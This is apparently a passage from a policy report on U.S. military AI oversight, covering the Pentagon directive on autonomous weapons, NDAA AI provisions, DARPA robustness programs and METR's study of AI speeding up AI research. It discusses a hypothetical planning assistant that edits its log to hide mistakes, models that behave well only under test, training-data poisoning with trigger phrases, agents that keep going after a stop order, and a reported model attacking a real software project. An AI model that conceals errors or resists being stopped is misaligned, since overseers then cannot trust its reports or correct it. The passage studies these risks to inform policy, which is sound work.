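Staffing may limit how much any new policy achieves. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The plan's working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI. The CDAO isn't responsible for the whole directive, but it shares the job of turning the Pentagon's AI principles into testable requirements, and a division with three staff can do little of that work.

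### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The biggest open question for the rewrite is whether it should cover software that helps choose targets. The main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record in March 2026. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven does not fire weapons.

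CSIS would extend the directive to targeting software, because such software can increasingly select targets and direct the drones that engage them. CSIS also points out that NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, so a definition that covers only the drone would leave out the software where the lethal decision is made.

This argument is persuasive about future software but less so about Maven today. CSIS expects such software to work without a human operator "soon", and it describes Maven as an intelligence and targeting tool that was not built to direct thousands of drones. If people still choose the targets, Maven isn't an autonomous weapon even under CSIS's proposed definition.

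The war with Iran shows why the question still matters. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, according to NOTUS, the US military mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear what part, if any, Maven or Claude played in that mistake. A Defense Department official, speaking of AI tools in general, told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for their lawful use, not the software. That leaves open whether the software proposed the school as a target or should have marked the old record as doubtful.

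Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A large headquarters may be able to keep up, since checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. But an analyst who looks at the same outdated record as the software will approve the same mistake, however long the check takes. A useful check needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph.

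Tests could measure this. If Maven counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive would require the Pentagon to test it in realistic conditions, which for targeting software surely include old records. Testers could hide 50 buildings that are no longer military among 1,000 possible targets, then count how many the software proposes, how many it marks as doubtful and how many the analysts catch. Such testing might not have saved the school, since a warning from the software helps only if someone acts on it.

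Supporters of AI targeting need better evidence for their claim that it makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the military's early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no sign that the software had reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that Maven was to blame, since the military may have changed whom it attacked or how often over the same period.

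Just Security is more cautious than CSIS and wants the Pentagon to clarify its definitions without overhauling them. It agrees that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and that autonomy may in future be spread across a network of platforms rather than contained in a single weapon.

A reasonable compromise seems to be to test software that proposes targets but reserve the senior reviews for systems that strike without further human input. This would cover Maven without requiring three senior officials to approve each major change. If the new directive leaves out targeting software, NSPM-11 still applies, because its four properties cover all the AI that national security agencies adopt. But an agency would have no detailed test procedure to follow, and no senior official outside the program would have to look at the results before a war.

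## Congress and the defense policy laws, December 2025 to December 2026

NSPM-11 and Directive 3000.09 are executive documents, which a president or defense secretary can rewrite. Congress can give the Pentagon duties that only another law can remove, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1071*, the act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Several of its AI provisions could carry safety requirements, but they let the Pentagon decide most of what those requirements would be. The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 is more specific, but it had apparently not become law as of early December 2026.

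### What the 2026 law requires

The table lists the four most relevant provisions, based on *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, Institute for Law & AI, 2026).

| Provision | Who must act | Deadlines | What the law fixes | What it leaves to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533, assessment of AI models | A team led by the CDAO | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 | Topics the framework must cover | The tests and pass marks |
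| Section 1535, steering committee on advanced AI | The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 | Subjects of the report, and a meeting at least every three months | Conclusions, staff and budget |
| Section 1513, security of AI systems | The Pentagon, working with industry and academia | Status update by 16 June 2026 | Threats to cover, and a duty to apply the measures to contractors | The measures themselves |
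| Section 1061, notice of waivers | The Pentagon | Within 30 days of each waiver of Directive 3000.09 | Contents of the notice | Whether to grant the waiver |

Section 1533 has the most potential as a purchasing lever. Its framework must cover performance standards, documentation of how a model was developed, testing procedures, assessment and validation methods, compliance with ethical principles, and security rules for cloud services. The team must also write department-wide guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon is considering. A contracting officer could turn those guidelines into a specification.

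How thoroughly the Pentagon assesses a model will depend on its "ultimate use case-based risk", a phrase the law doesn't define. A sensible team would put software that suggests targets at the top level and a chatbot that drafts memos near the bottom. Congress also set no performance thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a threshold written into law can go out of date and is hard to change. But without thresholds, one team could test whether models hide their errors, while another could accept a developer's signed statement that its model follows the ethical principles. Kraus (2026) warns in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the framework may turn out less safety-oriented than its text suggests, because Hegseth's AI strategy accepts so much risk.

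The steering committee has the broader task of forecasting the development of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), and proposing policies for evaluating it and limiting its risks. The law does not define AGI, although an earlier draft described it as having "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The committee's strategy must include guardrails that preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse. This is the provision that most clearly concerns systems whose goals could matter a great deal, but it places no duty on any developer. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. It then continues until the end of 2027 with no further report due.

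Section 1513 is the provision most certain to reach developers. The Pentagon must amend its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that the new security measures apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. A clause that implements this section would also satisfy Executive Order 14275, because a statute requires it. But the supplement doesn't cover other transaction agreements (OTAs), which the Pentagon used for the 2025 awards. Officials would have to cover those through "similar action", such as a standard term for OTAs.

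Section 1513 lists threats that include insiders, tampering and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, for example to plant a secret trigger phrase. Rules against data poisoning could make developers keep better records of their training data, which would also help anyone looking for misalignment. But a model trained on data that nobody tampered with can still learn to hide its mistakes.

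The Pentagon must weigh these measures against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development and deployment. The measures are also supposed to build on CMMC, a cybersecurity certification whose outside assessments the Pentagon suspended in July 2026.

Section 1061 gives Congress information about waivers but no power to block them. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Earlier laws already required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon needn't tell Congress when a waiver outlasts the estimate. A waiver estimated to last six months could therefore run for years without a second notice.

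### The deadlines and the pace of new models

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil nine days before the 2026 NDAA became law. It doesn't have to finish assessing its major AI systems until January 2028, almost 25 months after the launch. If a developer released a major model every four months, about six would appear in that time. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the military could adopt each one soon after its release, and the earlier ones could be retired before anyone had to assess them. It is also unclear whether a new version of an assessed model would need a new assessment.

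Long deadlines are defensible because test methods for language models are immature and a rushed framework might measure the wrong things. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon only 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and that deadline passed with no public result. The order of the deadlines may be a bigger problem than their length. NSPM-11 also required the national security agencies to revise their purchasing processes within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline was 3 October 2026, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, officials would coordinate the purchasing changes with the framework. Without coordination, the Pentagon could set up a fast purchasing process before it has decided how to assess the models.

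Releasing the framework in stages would partly solve the problem. The team could start with a few automated tests to run on every new version, such as the double-booking test for a planning assistant, and add harder tests later. The deadlines allow the team to finish early.

### The 500-user threshold

The duty to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year within the department. It also excludes systems that the Pentagon hasn't deployed for operations and that are used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation.

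GenAI.mil easily qualifies for an assessment, but a targeting cell's software might not. If it took 21 people one shift to check 1,000 proposed targets, three shifts would need 63 people. The cell could replace its whole staff several times a year and still have fewer than 500 users, so its software would not need an assessment, although a chatbot that helps 600 people write memos would. If the targeting software were wrong about 1% of those targets, it would propose ten wrong ones every shift, or 30 a day.

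Directive 3000.09 doesn't fill the gap. It excludes cyberspace capabilities and probably also targeting software separate from any weapon. A small specialist unit could be the only user of either. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users in the most consequential uses.

A threshold based on the number of users is simple to apply, and the Pentagon can't assess every small experiment by the same date. The framework may also apply to smaller systems, but without a deadline for assessing them. Congress could close most of this gap by extending the deadline to any system in the highest risk level, regardless of its number of users, since section 1533 already requires the team to create risk levels.

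Assessing the large platform might not help the small unit even if both use the same model. A model that behaves well as an office assistant may behave differently once a cyber unit gives it new instructions, access to hacking tools and a target.

### Whether the Pentagon met the 2026 deadlines

As of 30 June, three months after the deadline for creating the steering committee, no public document showed that it existed or had met. The Pentagon may have met the deadline anyway, because the law doesn't require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. The outcome of that request isn't public.

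It is also unclear whether the CDAO set up the assessment team by 1 June or whether the Pentagon delivered the security update due on 16 June. Congress may know, since the Pentagon must brief its defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone for the assessment team. But a developer that wants to prepare for the framework can't tell whether anyone has started writing it, and the CDAO division that works on responsible AI was badly short of staff early in the year.

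### The House and Senate bills for 2027

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees both approved bills in June 2026, while the Pentagon was due to rewrite Directive 3000.09 under NSPM-11. The House committee listed subjects for the Pentagon to cover, but the Senate committee wrote many of the rules itself.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon must update it within a year | Puts its review process into law |
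| Human judgment | Procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Intervention | Less specific | Human supervision, a way to intervene or stop, and fail-safes for manual control |
| Testing | Less specific | Criteria in law, with a role for the Pentagon's operational testing office |
| Incidents | A section on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
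| Deployment | A framework for deploying models rapidly | Use of AI agents "at scale and speed", with security standards for agents |

The House entries come partly from the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft. They may differ from what the full House passed, because the House allowed 320 floor amendments. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes the Senate's sections on agents.

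The House provision on rapid deployment is the one closest to Hegseth's own policy. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the CDAO would set up a framework for bringing models onto the Pentagon's enterprise platforms. The framework would cover security, authorization and governance as well as speed, so it could include safety tests. But the CDAO would be responsible both for deploying models quickly and for the assessments under section 1533, and its superiors can notice delays more easily than hidden errors.

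The Senate text goes further than the directive. According to Liang, systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The operational testing office would have to ensure that systems meet the directive's existing standard for performance in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might lack the capacity for this new duty. The duty could also help the office, because Hegseth justified the 2025 staff cuts partly by saying that no statute required some of its functions.

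The Senate bill would also turn versions of Anthropic's two disputed limits into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The weapons limit is looser than Anthropic's, since "appropriate" judgment can include a decision to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. Liang notes that the surveillance limit is less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. But elected lawmakers would be setting these limits, which answers Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do. The bill would also make fewer uses lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would permit less.

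A third ban covers using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered.

Much of the Senate language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Bipartisan support improved the provisions' chances in committee, but the Senate did not pass the defense bill.

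### The final text in December 2026

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House attached the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections bill, which gave some members a reason unrelated to defense to oppose the package. In the Senate, a vote on 14 July to move toward debating the committee's bill failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes in favor.

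Congress made little visible progress in the autumn. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put strong limits on military AI in the final law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, also cites the Senate committee's version of the NDAA.

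No final text appears to have been public by early December, so it is too soon to say which provisions survived. Such delays are common. Since fiscal year 1977, the NDAA has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the fiscal 2026 act took 78 days.

Some form of incident reporting seems most likely to survive, because both committees proposed it. The Senate's detailed rules for autonomous weapons are less certain, since the House preferred to leave the details to the Pentagon. Strained relations between Congress and the Pentagon could push lawmakers toward stricter language. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration. The 2026 provisions stay in force whatever happens to the new bill.

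### Goals, honesty and the wording of the laws

The main provisions mostly concern performance, security and human responsibility. None expressly requires a test of whether a model hides its errors or pursues goals of its own. The 2026 law excludes the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek because of who makes them, regardless of how they behave.

Several provisions are close enough to alignment that officials could use them to test for it. The ethical principles in section 1533 are one example, because the Pentagon's "governable" principle covers unintended consequences and behavior. Section 6602 of the same 2026 law requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, transparency and trustworthiness of its AI systems, among other qualities. Kraus includes systems the agencies buy as well as those they build. The agencies would still need a way to detect untrustworthy behavior, such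 as a planning assistant editing its log.

The Senate's intervention duty is easier to test because testers can order an agent to stop. An agent that kept going would fail, and the testers wouldn't need to know whether it had misunderstood the order or resisted it.

Records of target selection logic could be less informative for a language model than for a conventional program, which can record the rule it applied. A language model might supply only its own written explanation, which may be no more accurate than the planning assistant's log. Separate software that records the model's inputs and actions would provide better evidence.

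The proposed incident repository could reveal patterns that no single unit would notice. Suppose the planning assistant hides two mistakes a day in total across six air bases, and staff discover 5% of them. They would find about 36 a year, or six at each base, where staff might dismiss them as glitches. Someone reading all 36 reports together would probably see that the assistant tends to conceal errors. This would work only if the repository covered office software as well as weapons, and if staff reported a doctored log even when the cargo arrived on time. Requiring reports from developers would also help, because they may find the fault first in their own tests.

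The Senate bill also has a section on "biosecurity procurement requirements for covered artificial intelligence models". It probably addresses the risk that a model could help someone create a biological weapon, which would endanger the public but has little to do with whether the model performs its military task. If Congress kept the section, it would set a precedent for using military purchases to require broader safety work, although preventing misuse is a different problem from making a model honest.

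### What a statute can do that a memorandum can't

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that don't come from a statute, so it can't cancel the assessment of major AI systems under section 1533. But it might be able to waive a particular test within the framework, because the CDAO's team, not Congress, will have chosen it. To protect a test for honesty, Congress would have to name it in the law. It could require the framework to measure how often a model conceals errors from its operator, and leave the method and the pass mark to the Pentagon. The board couldn't waive that requirement, and the law wouldn't set a pass mark that soon goes out of date.

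Statutes can also apply regardless of how the Pentagon buys a model. Section 1533 covers models the department uses, so a developer with an OTA can't negotiate an exemption from the assessment, though it might still resist giving testers access to its training data.

A law also outlasts the officials who carry it out. The assessment team continues until the end of 2030, nearly two years into the next presidential term, while a new president could revoke NSPM-11 on the first day, just as NSPM-11 revoked its predecessor. Permanence also has drawbacks, especially for weapons. The Senate text would put the directive's reviews into law but doesn't directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still skip a review in an emergency. Congress should settle that before a war makes it urgent. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire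 after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them.

Congress had created the operational testing office by law, so Hegseth couldn't abolish it, but he could remove most of its civilian staff. Similarly, an assessment required by law can be thorough or brief, depending on how many people the Pentagon assigns to it.

Congress has ways to enforce a duty that the Pentagon neglects. One section of the Senate bill would withhold 15% of the travel money for the Air Force Secretary's office until the service delivers a missile strategy that the 2026 NDAA required. Lawmakers could similarly withhold travel money from Hegseth's office until the first results of the AI assessments arrive.

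## Whether military requirements advance alignment research or narrow it to mission assurance

The Pentagon also funds AI research through its research agency, DARPA, which has worked for years on making AI dependable and resistant to attack. Some of this work overlaps with alignment, but most of it starts from the question of whether a system will do its military job. That focus could advance alignment research or draw effort away from problems that commanders have not asked about.

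### What DARPA has paid for

DARPA began its Assured Autonomy program in 2017 to find ways to check, both before and during use, machines whose software learns. DARPA (2024) also lists programs on software in general, including Automated Rapid Certification of Software. Faster certification would have helped the Orange Book's evaluators, who took five years to evaluate Blacker. But reviewers can read the instructions that conventional software follows, while they could not find a tendency to hide mistakes in any line of a language model's code.

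DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program came closer to the problems of today's models. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of an altered stop sign that a person would still have read correctly, but that a self-driving car's software took for a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defenses protected against specific attacks chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted a new generation of defenses. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech and described their part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

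GARD produced Armory, a testbed where researchers try their defenses against known attacks. It also improved the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library. According to DARPA (2021), the library covers evasion (inputs designed to fool a model), poisoning (corrupted training data), extraction (copying a model) and inference (working out what was in a model's training data).

At least one frontier developer was involved. A DARPA official told ClearanceJobs (2024) that the agency had created some of its algorithms with Google researchers and released tools as open source. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA also gave some of the tools to the CDAO and planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024. It is unclear how much frontier developers have used the tools.

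DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, or AIQ, is the program most relevant to language models. Its researchers are testing whether mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what an AI system will and won't do. DARPA complains that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong after a simple rewording. Some AIQ teams are developing theories that predict a model's outputs. The software company Kitware leads the testing of those theories, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*.

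If AIQ succeeded, testers might be able to rule out a high failure rate without running 30,000 trials. But a guarantee covers only the property someone has defined, under the conditions the mathematics assumes. A proof that the planning assistant books flights correctly 99.9% of the time would not show whether it edits its log. The guarantees are also still an aim. Patrick Shafto said in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a talk about AIQ's first year, that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

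DARPA's *SABER* describes a newer program that will set up a team to attack the military's own AI. The team will start with autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Researchers have shown since 2014 that they can manipulate AI through its inputs, but mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings, so DARPA considers the security risks on a real battlefield "largely unknown". SABER's program manager said nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine several attacks. The solicitation carried by Everglade calls for a framework that operational testers can use, which could help fill one of the gaps left by staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office.

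BAE Systems, a defense company, received a SABER contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Neither BAE nor Kitware trains frontier models. DARPA's descriptions of AIQ and SABER give no budgets, so spending on this research is hard to compare with what developers spend on their own.

GARD and SABER both deal mainly with enemy attacks. The planning assistant edited its log without any enemy involved, so even a perfect defense against altered stop signs wouldn't have prevented it. Work on poisoning overlaps most with alignment research, because methods for finding a trigger phrase that an enemy planted might also find one that a model learned by accident.

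### The case that military requirements help

Commanders have good reasons to care about alignment. An agent that behaves unpredictably could ruin an operation, and so could one with a goal its operators don't know about, however well it did in tests. If that is right, much of alignment is already part of mission assurance, and a buyer who takes the mission seriously will eventually ask for it.

The worst alignment failures visibly hurt the mission, but many others don't. Suppose an AI planning assistant hides two mistakes a day, and one in 50 of them makes cargo late. A buyer who counts only late deliveries will see one failure every 25 days, on average, and miss the other 49 hidden mistakes. To catch those, the requirement has to cover concealment as well as late deliveries.

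The second argument is that techniques carry over to civilian uses. A method that protects a drone's vision system from poisoned data could also protect a bank's fraud detector. DARPA released GARD's tools publicly, and the AIQ solicitation posted on HigherGov strongly encourages open-source development. Early chips also reached civilian buyers after the military had paid for the first ones.

It is less certain how well AIQ's results will carry over to frontier models. The program aims to assess models without access to their internals. To speed this up, its researchers study the internals of open-source models, which have a similar architecture to proprietary ones. This is a sensible start, but models with the same architecture can be trained very differently, and training is where a model would learn to hide mistakes. DARPA would need to confirm its theories on the models the Pentagon buys.

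The third argument seems the strongest in principle. The military has secure buildings, staff with security clearances and a legitimate need to know how its systems work. It could therefore ask a developer for evidence that the developer would never publish or show to an academic. It could also make access a condition of the sale.

So far, though, the best-documented access has gone to METR, a small nonprofit that was not a customer. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR called this access "unprecedented". No comparable access by the Pentagon is public.

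Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A contractual right to access would be harder to withdraw, provided the buyer was willing to enforce it.

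### How a requirement can narrow safety

An example purchase illustrates the opposing case. An office writes a specification for a planning assistant, covering flights, cargo and deadlines. The specification doesn't mention logs because nobody in the office has seen an assistant edit its own log.

The purchasing rules do not force this omission. An official could add one line requiring the assistant to show every correction, but would first have to know about this kind of failure, and the people who know most about it work for the developers.

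Suppose testers then score the assistant on 1,000 tasks, 20 of which contain a clearly unlawful order, such as loading weapons onto an aircraft marked as a medical flight. If graders count completed tasks, a model that refuses those 20 and does everything else correctly scores 98%, while a model that obeys every order scores 100%. With a pass mark of 99%, only the model that obeys the unlawful orders passes.

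Better scoring would solve most of this. Testers could report two figures, the share of unlawful orders the model refuses and the share of lawful ones it wrongly refuses. Neither a model that refuses everything nor one that obeys everything would score well on both. A model that refused 5% of the lawful tasks would turn down 49 of the 980, a serious nuisance in a busy planning office. Military lawyers would have to decide which orders count as unlawful, but a test needs only the clear cases.

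The Pentagon may then classify the results. If testing shows that the assistant hides its errors, the developer would find out, but its competitors and outside researchers wouldn't. The Pentagon didn't name the three models in its medical red-teaming exercise, even though that wasn't a weapons test. It could keep its scenarios secret, so that developers can't train on them, and still publish its methods and overall failure rates. Military research on AI can be public, as GARD's open-source tools show.

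Finally, the developer will direct its effort toward what the test measures. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers and moves four of them to military acceptance testing. Their work could benefit every customer if they find out why the model conceals errors. But if they only train it to handle the Pentagon's flight scenarios, the company gains a certificate and loses a fifth of its alignment research.

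The 2025 awards were probably too small by themselves to support or divert much alignment research. The threat of exclusion is more powerful. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to permit two uses of its models, but it has not publicly punished any company for a model that hides mistakes. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about what its model refuses to do than about whether it hides mistakes.

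### Khlaaf and Myers West on safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the best-developed critique of AI safety in the military, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened it, which they call "safety revisionism". Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet stricter versions of the standards that other dangerous systems already meet. They fear that alignment will replace military standards, whereas many alignment researchers fear that those standards are too narrow.

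Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In his account, experts estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, and society decides through its democratic institutions how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no democratic body has set such a limit for AI, and that AI companies have in effect been choosing their own.

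They give several examples of changed meanings:

- A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used safety cases to set targets, which in the older method come from an earlier analysis of risk.
- Red-teaming in computer security means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization notices and responds. In AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.
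- General benchmarks test a model on assorted tasks. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and no certificate covers vehicles in general.

They instead use a numerical standard, Safety Integrity Levels, an established scale for how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The last column below applies the calculation for failure-free trials to the highest failure rate in each level.

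| Level | Failures when called on | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A number like this would have made the Pentagon's announcements much easier to judge. If the CDAO had said in 2025 that its prototypes had to reach level 2 on a defined task, outsiders would at least have known what counted as success. The scale also shows how demanding ordinary engineering standards are. The best models in Humanity's First Exam averaged 86% for consistency, which is below level 1.

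The paper's treatment of alignment is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West say that alignment is about a system's intent, whereas safety is about hazards, and that claims about intent rely on hypothetical scenarios. But they also write that safety means preventing harm from a system "including due to the system intent itself". By that definition, a model that conceals errors is a hazard. An ordinary hazard analysis could show that the log might differ from what happened, that the operator would then plan around false information, and that a separate record could prevent the harm. The engineer wouldn't need a theory of the model's intent, but would have to realize that software might cover up its own errors.

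Events since April 2025 have also weakened the complaint about hypothetical scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a test set up by the UK AI Security Institute, but the project and its maintainer were real.

Their method also needs a defined use, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably answer that the military shouldn't rely on a system for critical work until someone has defined the use and tested the system for it. That is a good rule for targeting software, but it would be hard to apply to millions of people writing memos. It also doesn't address the possibility that a model has learned dangerous behavior that appears only in a use nobody listed.

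Khlaaf and Myers West also claim that the companies use alignment, together with talk of an arms race with China, to speed up military adoption. The dispute over Claude only partly fits this account. Anthropic supplied a model for military operations, but it also gave up its Pentagon business over limits it defended partly on grounds of reliability. That defense is close to the kind of argument Khlaaf and Myers West want engineers to make.

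The two approaches could complement each other. Safety engineers would contribute a defined use, a threshold and independence from the supplier, while alignment researchers would identify failures that the engineers hadn't thought of, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military and civilian safety standards influence each other, so a military standard that combined the two approaches might spread to civilian use, though a low military standard could spread too.

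### Five alignment problems

The incentives vary considerably across alignment problems. The table compares what the Pentagon's rules require, the research it is known to fund, and the pressures against each kind of safety work.

| Problem | What military rules require | Related military research | What discourages the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | Transparent feedback in weapons, but no express test of honesty | AIQ, if someone defines honesty as a property to guarantee | Funding based on usage, and credit for fast deployment |
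| Concealed goals | Analysis of emergent behavior in weapons, and steerable "internal behavior" under NSPM-11 | GARD's work on poisoned data | Limited access to parameters and training data |
| Overseeing systems more capable than their testers | Human judgment over force, and controllability | AIQ, if its guarantees hold for stronger models | Cuts to testing staff, and a 30-day target for new models |
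| Refusing unlawful orders | Lawful use, but no known test of refusals | None known | Scores that count refusals as failures, and the risk of exclusion |
| Safe use of AI in AI research | Nothing directly | None known | A preference for the newest models |

Honesty is the easiest of the five to improve, because acceptance tests can already catch a doctored log. The Pentagon could start tomorrow.

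Overseeing a more capable system is much harder. Suppose an assistant plans 400 flights so cleverly that no human planner can tell whether a better schedule exists. Testers can check that the cargo arrives, but they may miss a choice that saves fuel this week and leaves the base short of spare parts in March. A second AI model could review the plan, but testers would then need to know whether that model is reliable and whether it overlooks the same mistakes. Military requirements for human control make this problem more urgent but don't provide a way to solve it.

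The incentives are most clearly wrong for refusals. Although "any lawful use" doesn't require a model to help with unlawful acts, the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives developers a reason to train fewer refusals of any kind, unless the Pentagon agrees to a list of refusals before delivery.

### Risks that arise before delivery

Better acceptance tests can't close the gap in the last row of the table. These tests apply to products that developers have chosen to sell. But frontier developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI, and some of the resulting risks arise inside the company, months before a military tester sees anything.

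Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that its agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The endpoint of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point.

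The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

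The main public measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

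METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was much less sure of this. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

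Readers have to take part of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR's benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to messier work. Even so, an assessment by an outside group with this much access, no payment from Anthropic and a public list of ways it could be wrong is much better evidence than a company's own announcement.

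Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to

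L^a × K^(1 − a)

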